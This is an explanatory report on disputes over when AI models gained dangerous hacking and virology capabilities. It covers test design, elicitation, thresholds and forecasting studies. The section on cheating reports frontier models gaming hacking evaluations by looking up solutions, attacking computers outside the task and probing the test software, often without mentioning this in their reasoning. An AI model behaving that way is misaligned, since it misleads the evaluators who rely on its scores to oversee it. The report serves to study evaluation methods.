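# When experts and formal tests disagree about whether AI has gained a dangerous capability

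## Who says that a dangerous capability has arrived, and on what evidence

Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind build large AI models that write text and computer code and, with the right software, can operate a computer on their own. A model has a dangerous capability if it can do something that could enable severe harm, such as break into defended networks or help someone make a biological weapon. The capability arrives when a model first has it, even if no one has shown this yet.

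Much of the disagreement arises because nobody can tell what a model can do from how it was built. People have to find out by trying, and they try at different times, on different versions and with different amounts of effort, so they reach different dates for when a capability arrived.

The dates matter because decisions depend on them. Anthropic published the first company policy for managing catastrophic risks from its models in September 2023. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis from the AI governance research organisation GovAI, reports that 11 other companies have since adopted similar policies and that lawmakers in California, New York and the European Union have built on them. A company may release a model without the protections it needs if it dates a capability's arrival too late, but dating it too early holds back a useful product and may lead people to dismiss the company's next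 warning.

### Commentators, developers and evaluators

Commentators are informed people outside the companies, such as security professionals, academics, forecasters and bloggers. They see released models, published papers and reported incidents, usually after a delay. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) measured part of that delay. It covered 18,574 papers that test language models in fields such as medicine, law and coding, and compared the models in each paper with the best one publicly available at the time of testing. The median paper trailed by 10.45 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which merges many benchmarks into one scale. For comparison, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 is ahead of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model one major version older, by only about three-quarters as much.

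The figure leans on estimated testing dates. Among the 746 papers that give a date and test a model with an index score, the median gap was only 3.52 points. But the reporting problem doesn't depend on the size of the gap. Gringras and Salahshoor estimate that about half the abstracts draw conclusions about "AI" in general, and only a fifth of the full papers on reasoning models disclose whether the testers had switched the reasoning on. Someone who reads that "AI fails at diagnosis" may be reading about a cheap model from two years ago. (Whether the best current model would have passed is a separate matter, which the audit did not test.)

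A commentator who warns early of a dangerous capability attracts readers and, if the warning comes true, gains a reputation for foresight. One who expresses doubt gains a reputation for sober judgment. Neither is likely to suffer much for being wrong, since few people go back and check.

Developers see far more than outsiders because they have the unreleased models, the full records of test runs and the daily experience of their own staff. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) relies on that experience when assessing AI research capability. The company may use evidence about its own progress alongside formal tests, because it does not expect outsiders to put much more effort into AI research than it does.

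A developer has incentives both to announce a dangerous capability and to avoid admitting it. Saying that a model can hack also tells customers and investors that it is strong, which they may like to hear. But admitting that a capability has arrived can oblige the company to delay a release or spend money on security, and rivals may not wait. After OpenAI revised its policy in April 2025, Fortune (2025) reported that the company would now consider releasing a model with what it called "critical risk" if a rival had already released a similar one. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) argues more generally that if one developer paused while others carried on, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. That argument may well be sound, but it also suits a company that wants to keep releasing models.

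Evaluators produce a narrower kind of evidence. They run capability evaluations, which are structured tests of what a model can do, with fixed tasks and a scoring rule. Some evaluators are third parties, meaning bodies outside the developer. METR, a research nonprofit, and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government organisation founded in 2023, are two that recur in the disputes of 2023 to 2026. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes AISI's mission as equipping governments with a scientific understanding of the risks. Third parties face two pressures that are difficult to measure. They generally need the developer's cooperation to test a model before release, which gives them a reason to avoid false alarms and quarrels. They also exist because dangerous capabilities may be real, which gives them a reason to look hard for them.

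Developers run formal tests too, so a single company report often contains both a score and the company's opinion of what the score means. It is useful to assess these two kinds of evidence separately, because a company can draw a mistaken conclusion from a correct score.

### One test, from threat to threshold

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025), for example, sets out the company's reasoning, starting with the threat. Staff began with more than ten of the most damaging cyberattacks of the previous 15 years, including ransomware, espionage and self-spreading worms. They divided each attack into seven phases, from reconnaissance to the attacker's final actions. One or two specialists per case estimated what each phase had cost, and the staff estimated how much of it AI could foreseeably automate. The company was therefore looking for a model that makes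 serious attacks much cheaper.

Nobody can test that directly without attacking someone, so the company uses stand-in tasks. Its "key skills" benchmark consists of hacking challenges set at the level of an experienced professional. An earlier round had eight challenges, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), covering reconnaissance, building and using tools, and operational security (avoiding detection).

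To attempt such a task, a model needs a scaffold, the software around it that supplies tools, memory and repeated attempts. On its own, a language model only produces text. The scaffold runs that text as a command, returns the result and prompts the model for the next step. Under METR's (2024) guidelines for this kind of testing, the model must at least be able to reason in writing, use a command line and see its output, and have some way of managing tasks too long for it to process at once.

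Then the testers decide how many attempts to allow and how long each may run. They usually measure length in tokens, the word fragments that a model reads and writes. These choices affect what the score means. The AI Security Institute ran seven models through a cyber range, a simulated company network in which a complete attack takes 32 steps. With 10 million tokens per attempt, Claude Opus 4.6 completed 9.8 steps on average. The best single run in the study completed 22. Someone worried about a patient attacker would quote the best run instead of the average, which reflects a typical attack.

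Gemini 3 Pro solved 11 of the 12 hard challenges in the older version of the key skills benchmark, but in a newer version it solved none of 13 challenges from start to finish. Google DeepMind compared these results with its Critical Capability Level, the point at which a model helps enough with high-impact attacks to add expected harm "at severe scale". It concluded that the model had reached an earlier alert level but not the critical one.

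That conclusion may have been right, but the scores alone do not establish it. The older set of challenges was close to saturation, the point at which the best models score too high for a test to tell them apart. Gemini 3 Pro completed none of the newer set, and that score does not show how far it got. Its ability lay somewhere between the two sets. The company had also defined its critical level in terms of harm, which the number of solved challenges does not measure, so experts had to judge whether the model had reached it.

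### Elicitation, and why a failed test shows less than a passed one

Elicitation is the work of drawing out a model's best performance through prompts, tools, computing budget or further training. The AI Security Institute, in *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, lists some of the methods: prompts that encourage the model to break a task into parts, access to the internet or a programming tool, several candidate answers from which testers keep the best, or several copies of the model that criticise one another. Underelicitation is testing a model in a way that shows less than it can do. It happens in fairly mundane ways:

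- The tools are poor. A bug that cuts off half the instructions can sink a run before the model has made a single mistake of its own.
- The testers allow few attempts. A model that succeeds 5% of the time will most likely fail a single try, yet over 20 independent tries it has a 64% chance of at least one success ($1 - 0.95^{20}$).
- The budget runs out. The AI Security Institute's *More compute, more capability* reports that, in hacking and software tasks, the tokens a model needs grow with the time a skilled human would need. A fixed cap therefore cuts off the longest tasks first, and those are often the worrying ones.
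- The testers have an old checkpoint, a saved version of the model from one moment in its development. Outside testers of Gemini 3 Pro worked on an earlier version, which Google DeepMind judged not materially different from the final one.
- The model refuses. It may decline on ethical grounds, or insist that it cannot use the internet when it can. METR treats both as faults in the test, since a small amount of extra training would probably remove them.

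Developers make these mistakes too. Anthropic's policy page (2026) includes an admission from October 2024 that some of its tests had lacked basic techniques, such as letting the model reason in writing or picking the best of several answers. The company thought the risk of greatly underestimating the model's abilities was low.

Test results are therefore better evidence that a model has a capability than that it lacks one. In *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, Barnett and Thiergart (2024) explain that completing a task sets a lower bound on a model's ability, but failing it doesn't set an upper bound, because a better scaffold or more training might have produced a success.

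The lower bound can be wrong, because a model may have memorised the solution, guessed luckily or benefited from a scoring error. METR recommends checking for each, and a tester can usually settle such doubts by reading the record of the run. Doubts about a failure are harder to settle. Even a model with a true success rate of 26% would fail ten independent attempts at a task about one time in twenty. That calculation also applies only to the set-up that the testers used, and a better one might raise the success rate.

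Some failures are better evidence of inability than others, so METR proposes sorting them. "Spurious" failures come from bugs, refusals or bad habits that are easy to correct, and testers should fix these or count the run as a success. "Real" failures, such as faulty reasoning about a difficult technical idea, have no obvious fix. Testers should try to reduce them using practice tasks, then count any that remain as failures. Tradeoffs fall between the two, because a fix for one task may worsen performance on another. A failure that remains after these steps is decent evidence of inability. METR acknowledged that it had not yet carried out a full evaluation this way and that its categories were informed guesses.

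Another check is to keep raising the budget and watch the score. If the score is still climbing when testing stops, the reported figure is only a lower bound. If it has gone flat, the case for a real limit is stronger, though *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) warns that the rules of the test can also flatten the line, for instance by giving the model no useful way to use a larger budget. Intuition is a bad guide to when scores will level off. In *Many Benchmarks Scores Would Appear Much Higher*, joelbkr recalls that the people collecting data on a set of machine-learning research tasks all expected the curves to bend soon because the models looked so clumsy, but the curves kept rising.

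A model's failure on a test for a dangerous capability can still be useful evidence. Barnett and Thiergart accept this where the worry is human misuse, because evaluators then only need to get more out of the model than the likely attackers would, rather than find the limit of what it could ever do. That is feasible when the attackers are amateurs, but much less so when the attacker is a state. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) also cautions that gaps in testing create uncertainty but do not prove that a dangerous hidden ability exists.

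### Whether a model can, how often, and whether it matters

People who disagree about whether a dangerous capability has arrived are often answering different questions. One question is whether a model can do the task at all. If a model breaks into a simulated company network once in 50 attempts, that one success is enough to show that it can, as long as the success was genuine.

It cannot do so reliably, but how much that matters depends on who is using it. A 2% success rate is enough for an attacker who can practise in private or has thousands of potential victims, but not for one who must get into a particular bank, where the first clumsy attempt sets off an alarm.

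Testing the model on the simulated network can't show whether it changes outcomes in the world. That depends on uplift, meaning how much better or faster people do a task with AI than without it, and on how many people want to do the task, what else stops them and how quickly defenders respond. In its tests on weapons of mass destruction, Google DeepMind found that Gemini 3 Pro's answers were generally accurate and saved people time, but added little to what the web already offered and left out necessary detail. A quiz on the same subject would have measured only their accuracy. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that some problems may appear only in real use, so tests before release would miss them.

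A researcher who announces that AI can now hack because it succeeded once, and a security chief who replies that it can't because the number of break-ins has not changed, may both have their facts right, because they are answering different questions. Tests are best at showing that an ability exists, repeated runs are needed to show that it is reliable, and only trials with people or records of real incidents bear directly on outcomes. The date a capability arrived can differ by years depending on whether the question is about existence, reliability or outcomes.

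### Thresholds and alert levels

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* covers twelve company safety policies, most of which describe capability thresholds that the company compares with test results. If a model reaches a threshold, the company must have specified protections in place. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, for example, a model that reaches the "High" level must have sufficient safeguards before the company deploys it. At "Critical", the safeguards must also be in place during development, even if the company doesn't plan to release the model.

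The wording of a threshold determines what it measures. A model can reach OpenAI's High level for hacking by, among other ways, automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets. ailabwatch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* calls this criterion vague and points out that AI might give human hackers an enormous boost before it automates anything. A threshold based on automation could miss the resulting change in outcomes.

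Some companies add an alert level below the critical one. Models improve between tests, so a company that waits for the critical level may discover that a model passed it some time ago. Google DeepMind sets its alert thresholds to give warning before the next full assessment is due. When a model reaches one, the company examines it more closely and prepares a response plan. The plan usually adds protections, but if the company judges that the model is still far from the critical level, it may raise the alert threshold instead. Gemini 2.5 Pro was the first model to reach the alert threshold for hacking, and Gemini 3 Pro also reached it. The company found that neither model had reached the critical level. In April 2026 it also introduced "tracked" levels for harms that are significant but less severe than those the alerts warn of.

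An alert level works only if lesser abilities appear before the dangerous one, early enough for people to act. Barnett and Thiergart doubt that anyone can count on this, since a single improvement in training or tooling could produce the warning sign and the danger at the same time. Anthropic's experience partly supports this doubt. Its first policy called for a safety margin equal to a sixfold increase in scale, but in October 2024 Anthropic acknowledged that its techniques could not give confident predictions over that margin. It relied on observation and rough estimates instead.

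A company may act on the possibility of a dangerous capability when tests cannot settle whether a model has it. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (August 7, 2026), OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra, a model it had not yet released, had reached the Critical level. A model reaches that level if it can find unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems and build exploits (working methods of using those flaws to do something unauthorised) without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack given only a general goal. OpenAI paused internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security rules and began monitoring all use of Astra as an agent. It did not claim that Astra had reached the Critical level, so it would be unfair to call the announcement a false alarm if Astra turned out to lack the ability.

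*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the twelve policies on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and the median was 18%. The criteria are demanding for a young field, and they measure what companies have written down, which may differ from what they do. Still, it is hard to dismiss the paper's complaint that thresholds use words like "severe" without a measurable condition and that companies keep wide discretion over important steps such as pausing development. Anthropic partly concedes this, stating that it cannot yet specify in detail which tests will determine whether a model has passed a threshold. So when a company reports that a model is below a threshold, it is reporting a judgement that outsiders often can't reconstruct.

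### How to date an arrival after the fact

For each dispute, we need to know what the commentators, the developer and the evaluators said, when they said it, and which question they were answering. We also need to know what later settled the matter, such as a better test of the same model, a trial with people, or a documented incident. A source erred early if it said a model had a dangerous capability that it lacked, and late if it denied a capability that the model had.

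A capability may exist before anyone demonstrates it, so the first success gives only the latest possible date of arrival. Suppose a developer finishes a model in March, evaluators fail to get a certain attack out of it in April, and another team succeeds in October using the same model and a better scaffold. The model had the capability by March, so the evaluators missed it in April, even if they reported their results accurately. Attackers may not have been able to use it until someone built the better scaffold. That is a good reason to date outcomes separately, but it doesn't change when the capability arrived.

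A single success disproves a claim that AI lacks a capability, but defenders of a premature announcement can always answer failed tests by saying that the testers did not try hard enough. Any record of past errors will therefore be biased toward mistaken denials, even if premature announcements are equally common.

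## The 2024 hacking tests that showed too little

In April 2024 Meta published *CyberSecEval 2* (Bhatt, Chennabasappa and colleagues, 2024), a suite of security tests meant partly to track how well language models could exploit flaws in software. The researchers generated programs of about 100 lines, planted a flaw in each and asked the model for an input that would trigger it. They generated most of the programs at random, so a model could not simply have memorised the answers.

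In the buffer overflow tests, a program set aside a fixed stretch of memory for its input, and the model had to send enough text to overflow it and change a neighbouring value. A model earned half a point for changing the value and a full point for changing it to what the test required. Other tests involved subtler memory errors, attacks on databases and puzzles about what input a program would accept.

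Most of the models scored zero on both the database attacks and the buffer overflows. Even GPT-4 Turbo, one of OpenAI's strongest models at the time, solved only 20% of the database attacks. Bhatt and colleagues noticed that models that were better at programming were also better at exploitation, so they expected progress. But they concluded that models were unlikely to disrupt hacking or defence "in their present states".

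### The same tests with tools and room to reason

Two months later, two members of Project Zero, Google's team for finding unknown software flaws, argued that Meta had made the tests unrealistically hard. Glazunov and Brand (2024) pointed out that each model received a whole source file and had to reply with a single string, without writing down any reasoning or running the program to see what its answer did. Human researchers form a guess, test it and correct it, which Meta's set-up did not allow.

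Their own system, Project Naptime, gave the model a code browser, a Python interpreter for calculations and a debugger for watching the program run. The testers encouraged the model to reason at length, let it take up to 16 steps per attempt and ran up to 20 independent attempts at each task. A checker automatically confirmed whether each attack had worked.

The best score on the buffer overflow tests rose from 0.05 to 1.00. On the "advanced memory corruption" tests, where the model must make a program crash, it rose from 0.24 to 0.76. The 0.76 was too high because many of the programs also crashed on any unexpected character, so a model could pass without finding the planted flaw. Glazunov and Brand spotted this shortcut, removed it and reran the tests. GPT-4 Turbo's score fell from 0.76 to 0.55, and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro had the new best score, 0.58.

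They had also re-run Meta's original prompt, which makes it possible to see roughly which change produced the gain. These are the scores for GPT-4 Turbo, with the shortcut removed:

| Set-up | Buffer overflow | Memory corruption |
|---|---|---|
| Meta's prompt, one attempt | 0.02 | 0.12 |
| Meta's prompt and a better crash detector, one attempt | not run | 0.26 |
| Meta's prompt, 20 attempts | 0.20 | 0.32 (with the detector) |
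| Naptime, one attempt | 0.71 | 0.32 |
| Naptime, 20 attempts | 1.00 | 0.55 |

On buffer overflows, most of the improvement came from the tools and the reasoning. A single attempt with them scored far higher than 20 attempts without them, which earned only half-points. This makes sense because the task needs exact arithmetic about positions in memory. The model can do the arithmetic in Python and use the debugger to see how far off its guess was.

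The results for memory corruption are more mixed. More than half of the improvement on a single attempt came from the crash detector, which did not change the model's behaviour. Some inputs had presumably been corrupting memory without reliably crashing the program, and the old set-up counted them as failures. Tools added little on a single attempt, and Gemini 1.5 Pro did slightly worse with them (0.22, against 0.27 without). They helped more over repeated attempts. GPT-4 Turbo reached 0.55 with tools and 0.32 without. Counting a task as solved if any of 20 attempts succeeds seems fair here, because an attacker can also see whether a program has crashed.

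Weaker models struggled to use the tools. Given 20 attempts, the older GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 0.21 on buffer overflows with the tools, hardly better than its 0.19 without the tools. Part of the problem was that the prompt left out that the model had to exploit a flaw. When Glazunov and Brand added one sentence explaining this, the score of Gemini 1.5 Flash, a smaller Google model, rose from 0.26 to 0.72.

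GPT-4 Turbo had not improved in the meantime, since it still scored close to Meta's figures under Meta's prompt. It could already exploit these flaws in April, but the test had not shown it. Bhatt and colleagues had written that reliable success on tests of this design would indicate "a significant breakthrough" in exploiting vulnerabilities. Glazunov and Brand did not treat success on one category as a breakthrough. They thought models still needed substantial progress before they could affect the daily work of security researchers. Every test program contained a flaw and took its input in the same way, whereas much of the real work is finding out where to look.

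Meta and Google largely agreed about AI's practical effect on security in 2024, but disagreed about what the models could do. Meta may well have been right about the practical effect, but its test scores were weak evidence for that view.

Trade press coverage left out some of this. SC Media's *Google framework helps LLMs perform basic vulnerability research* reported that no model had come close to passing Meta's tests and described Naptime as an answer to "a fundamental shortcoming in LLMs" (large language models), although Glazunov and Brand had put much of the blame on the testing.

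### Big Sleep finds a real flaw

Naptime grew into Big Sleep, a joint project with Google DeepMind. In early October 2024, less than six months after Meta's paper, Big Sleep's agent found a flaw in SQLite, a widely used database engine. Google Project Zero (2024) believed this was the first public case of an AI agent finding an unknown, exploitable memory flaw in widely used software. Another team's system had found a less serious SQLite bug earlier that year. SQLite's developers fixed the flaw Big Sleep found the day they heard of it, before it reached an official release.

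The researchers made the task easier by giving the agent recent changes to SQLite's code as starting points and asking it to look for related problems that might remain. In the successful run, Gemini 1.5 Pro formed a theory about one part of the code and tried a test, which failed because an extension was missing. It then searched for a substitute, wrote a new test and hit a slightly different bug from the one it had been looking for. Under Meta's rules, the run would have ended with the first failed test.

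Project Zero also checked whether ordinary methods would have found the flaw. The usual method is fuzzing, in which a program feeds many altered inputs to the software and waits for a crash. Existing fuzzing set-ups had missed the flaw, partly because of how they were configured, and a fresh attempt failed to find it in 150 hours of processor time. But the team called its results highly experimental and thought that a fuzzer built for a specific target would probably be at least as effective as the model. The team published no success rate, so the case shows that a model could find such a flaw with expert help, but not how often.

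On 1 November, Willison (2024), a programmer who blogs about language models, highlighted the lesson that they are well suited to finding variants of known flaws. This is much more specific, and more useful, than saying that models are good or bad at hacking. The belief that models could barely exploit software had lasted about two months when Naptime undermined it, and less than half a year when a model found a serious flaw in real code.

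### Do published tests still show too little?

Academic papers often still understate what AI can do, though it is hard to say by how much. Gringras and Salahshoor's audit *Frontier Lag* found that the median paper tested a model 10.45 index points behind the best available one. The audit started from 112,303 records published between January 2022 and April 2026. Gringras and Salahshoor used a language model to pick out the papers that tested named models and extract the details, then checked a sample by hand. If a paper tested several models, they generally counted the strongest.

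Few papers state when the tests took place, so the auditors usually assumed a date 180 days before publication. The median gap is 14.84 points if the tests took place on the day of publication, but only 3.83 if they took place a year earlier. The gap was positive under every assumption the auditors tried, and it grew by about 4 points a year. In 810 of the 8,775 papers from 2025, the strongest model was GPT-3.5 or older, although most of these papers named only "ChatGPT" and the auditors had to guess the version.

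The audit measured how well papers describe their testing methods; it could not directly measure how far those methods lag. Among papers with full text available and a tool-capable model, 5.6% disclosed whether the model had any tools. Only 36 of 3,052 papers reported every setting that applied. Gringras and Salahshoor also sketch how a score of 80.8% on a programming benchmark might fall to 9.9% through nine successive downgrades. I would not put much weight on the 9.9% figure, because they estimated six of the steps and the other three also involved switching to an older model.

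Gringras and Salahshoor found that papers concluding AI can't do something did not clearly trail further behind the newest models than papers with positive conclusions. This counts against the simplest reading of their audit, which is that old models are the main reason for negative conclusions. The audit also did not cover security research, and its main measure would have missed the fault in CyberSecEval 2, because Meta tested a strong, recent model in a poor set-up.

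Specialist evaluators now routinely give models tools and room to reason, and their difficulty has become deciding how many tokens to allow. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, written with the security company Irregular, reports that larger budgets rarely changed results until late 2025, because models got stuck early. Newer models could make good use of budgets 10 to 50 times larger than usual. About 8% of AISI's tasks were solved only when the limit rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. An average run at the higher limit cost around $10, which is trivial for a serious attacker but adds up quickly for an evaluator who has to repeat many tasks.

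A higher token limit also changes estimates of a model's time horizon. This is usually defined as the length of task the model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. The AI Security Institute used a stricter success rate of 80%. For the leading models, raising the limit from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased the estimated horizon on hacking tasks from roughly 2 hours to 14. It also made progress over the previous year look about 60% steeper, so a low limit can lead people to underestimate both how capable models are and how fast they are improving.

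The gains from larger token budgets vary a lot between subjects. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* compared budgets typical of published tests with much larger ones. Scores rose by about 12 percentage points on average on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, but by only 0.3 points on SWE-Bench Pro, a software engineering test whose usual budget was already generous. On the paper's set of short hacking tasks, all ten models were still improving when they reached the 50-million-token limit.

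In some hacking tests, larger token budgets made less difference. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026), which reports on a joint testing exercise, found that a much larger budget barely raised one model's success rate on Cybench, a public set of hacking challenges, even though the model had hit its token limit in about 81% of its failures. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) found that larger budgets did help on Cybench, though unevenly. On a test of defensive work, Claude Opus 4.8 came first while using about a tenth as many tokens as the DeepSeek models.

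### Cheating and scores that are too high

Meta accidentally created the shortcut in the Naptime tests when it generated the programs. Newer models often look for shortcuts themselves. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, published in July 2026, defines cheating as reaching a goal through an action outside the task's scope or against its rules. All five models in the analysis tried to cheat on hacking tasks without being prompted. They searched the internet for solutions, attacked computers that were not the target and probed the test software for the answer. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) gives rates from 7.8% of runs for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4, with 475 runs per model.

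These are rates of attempted cheating, and an attempt inflates a score only if it succeeds and nobody notices. AISI's automated monitor probably missed some attempts. But AISI staff also read the transcripts behind the published results, and to the best of their knowledge, no successful cheat remains in those results.

The better evidence on successful cheating comes from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, by Hamin and Edelman, reports a search of the centre's old test logs, which found that cheating had produced the solution in at least 0.3% of logs on Cybench. The share was 4.8% on an internal benchmark of known software flaws, where models had crashed the target server by overloading it instead of exploiting the flaw. Even that modest share matters a great deal when honest success is rare, because a model that could honestly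 solve 5% of the tasks would appear to solve nearly twice as many.

In these cases, poor elicitation distorted scores more than cheating did. It hid almost all of GPT-4 Turbo's ability on buffer overflows and cut the leading models' estimated time horizon to about a seventh. The largest inflation came from the Naptime shortcut, which added 0.21 to one score. The comparison is only rough because it rests on a handful of cases that someone happened to catch.

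Cheating is also easier to find afterwards, because a reader of the transcript can see the model looking up the answer. But evaluators still have to guard against cheating as they push elicitation further. Internet access can reveal what a model is able to do, yet Hamin and Edelman found models using it to look up walkthroughs of the challenges.

Asking the models about cheating doesn't reliably expose it. AISI found that they described their cheating as wrong less than half the time and often did not mention it in their written reasoning. People therefore have to check the transcripts, but AISI worries that faster releases will leave too little time for that. Cheating had already significantly affected METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol.

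## Virology: experts expected the test result too late and the practical effect too soon

The 2024 hacking tests scored AI models too low, whereas in virology, models scored higher than most forecasters expected, and people disagreed about what a high score meant for someone working in a laboratory. The Forecasting Research Institute, a group that studies how well people predict, ran two studies. In the first, most respondents thought AI wouldn't match a top team of virologists on a hard test until after 2030, but a model had done it by April 2025. In the second, forecasters expected AI to help beginners in a laboratory much more than it did.

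### What the Virology Capabilities Test measures

SecureBio, an organisation that works on preventing pandemics, built the test to find out whether AI can give the advice that a junior researcher usually gets from an experienced colleague. According to SecureBio's *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance*, each of the 322 questions describes a practical problem in a virology experiment, and many include a picture. The test-taker has to identify the mistake or choose the next step. Sixty-eight virologists submitted more than 500 questions based on their own experience. Other experts reviewed each one without knowing who had written it, and SecureBio removed any that non-experts could answer by searching the web.

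Virologists answered only questions in their stated areas of expertise and averaged 22.1%. OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8% on the whole test and outperformed 94% of the virologists on the questions that matched their expertise.

Virologists can be good at their jobs and still score 22.1%. They wrote the questions about problems where they thought people would fail without experienced help, and the answer key records what a few of them agreed on. An expert working alone often disagrees with that consensus. SecureBio suspects that models do well because they have learned from the writing of the whole field, so asking one is a little like polling many specialists. It also found a few cases where models' answers consistently differed from the key, and it isn't obvious which was right.

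o3 gave the agreed answer to slightly under half of a set of very hard troubleshooting questions. Its score does not show what share of failed experiments it could rescue, and SecureBio cautions that the test does not measure how hazardous a model is. The test also leaves out general methods of molecular and cell biology, which made up most of the later laboratory trial.

### The forecast of "after 2030"

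Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters (generalists with a proven record of accurate probability forecasts) when AI would reach various capabilities. One was beating the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test. The median respondent thought this would not happen until after 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute then worked with SecureBio to test human teams and found that o3 could already match the top one. The institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* adds that models had probably also reached another capability in the survey, giving strong answers to long written questions about biological threats.

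The respondents were therefore at least five years out. They had some excuse, because the relevant scores were not yet public. When SecureBio tested older models, it found that Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, released in February 2024, had already beaten the median virologist. That is an easier standard than beating the best team, but it means that a model had passed the typical specialist more than a year before SecureBio announced it. Many specialists may also have had little feel for the tools. SecureBio asked some of the virologists who had taken part whether they used language models in their work, and all of them said no. (They were not the people who made the forecasts, so this is only a hint.)

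The median expert had put the annual risk of a human-caused epidemic killing more than 100,000 people at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI matched the top team on the test. AI had now matched that team, so a reader could conclude that the experts believed the risk was already five times as high.

There are two reasons to distrust that reading. First, the experts were imagining that AI would reach this level years earlier than they expected. In that case AI would probably also be advancing faster in other ways, which may account for some of the extra risk. Second, they put the risk at 1.5% if AI got a high score on a test, but at only 1.25% if it enabled half of all non-experts to make a living influenza virus, which is much closer to an actual catastrophe. People find it hard to give consistent answers about such small probabilities, so the gap may be noise, but it's difficult to see why a high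 test score should imply as much risk as the practical ability.

AI Frontiers' *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills* went further, arguing that publicly available models had raised biological risk "by orders of magnitude", partly because so few people had the skills before. That follows only if a model's advice gives ordinary people those skills, and no ordinary people took part in the test.

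### The Active Site trial

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial that Active Site, a research nonprofit, ran in the summer of 2025. Active Site recruited 153 people with minimal laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, and gave them eight weeks of four-hour sessions in an equipped laboratory. It randomly assigned 76 of them to use the internet without language models and 77 to use both the internet and the leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, with the companies' safety classifiers switched off. Everyone first had four hours of training in using language models. They then received goals and safety training but no instruction in the laboratory techniques. The staff who judged the results did not know which group each sample came from.

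Three of the trial's five tasks were its core: growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing a virus that cannot reproduce by itself. These stand in for the skills someone would need to build a virus from its genetic sequence. The main measure was how many people completed all three. In the group with AI, 4 of 77 people (5.2%) did, compared with 5 of 76 (6.6%) in the group without it.

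Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* gives the success rates task by task:

| Task | Internet and AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Handling small volumes of liquid (warm-up) | 82% | 78% |
| Growing cells | 69% | 55% |
| Assembling DNA | 16% | 18% |
| Producing the virus | 18% | 12% |
| Measuring RNA (extra task) | 10% | 7% |
| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% |

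The group with AI did better on four of the five tasks, though chance could plausibly explain each difference. The strongest evidence of a real benefit comes from the cell-growing task. Among people who attended nearly every session, 80% succeeded with AI and 63% without, a difference that chance would rarely produce. People with AI also finished this task about six days sooner. The AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of the 22 steps that Hong and colleagues tracked across all the tasks after the warm-up.

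The main result is fragile because it rests on only nine successes. Two more in the AI group would have put that group ahead. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio between the groups runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with AI cutting the success rate to about a quarter or multiplying it by more than two and a half. Hong and colleagues calculate that, with so few people succeeding, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. They later pooled the results from all five tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62. This analysis was not planned in advance, but it uses much more of the data.

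All of this is decent evidence that mid-2025 models did not transform what beginners could do in eight weeks, but weak evidence that the models made no difference.

### What the forecasters had predicted

Before anyone knew the outcome, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 77 people to predict it. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, give these median forecasts for the share of novices who would complete all three core tasks:

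| Group | Internet and AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| 30 superforecasters | 16% | 8% |
| 30 biosecurity experts | between the other two groups | between the other two groups |
| 17 virologists | 40% | 30% |
| All 77 | 27% | 12% |
| Actual result | 5.2% | 6.6% |

The organisers had been more optimistic than the forecasters as a whole. To work out how many participants they needed, they assumed success rates of 40.4% with AI and 18.8% without it.

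The small sample does not explain the gap between the 27% forecast and the result. If the true rate had been 27%, a group of 77 would have produced four or fewer successes in about one in a million trials. Even at the superforecasters' 16%, this would have happened in only about one in 300. The forecast of how much AI would *add* is harder to dismiss, because a rise from 12% to 27% is a 2.25-fold increase, which is within the trial's confidence interval.

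Virologists did worst on both success rates, but they did not expect AI to make an especially large difference. Their medians imply that AI would raise success by about a third, whereas the superforecasters' medians imply a doubling. The pooled estimate of 1.4 is closer to the virologists. Their big mistake was to think that three in ten beginners could do the work with nothing but the internet. Perhaps people who have done something for years forget how hard it was to learn. (The two medians come from separate questions, so the ratio need not match any one virologist's opinion.)

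The differences between the groups are also noisy. There were only 17 virologists, and none of Parry and colleagues' comparisons between groups was statistically significant. When they repeatedly resampled the forecasts, the groups came out in the same order more than 75% of the time, which is only suggestive evidence. Of the 15 people who did best across 12 questions about the trial, ten were superforecasters, five were biosecurity experts and none were virologists.

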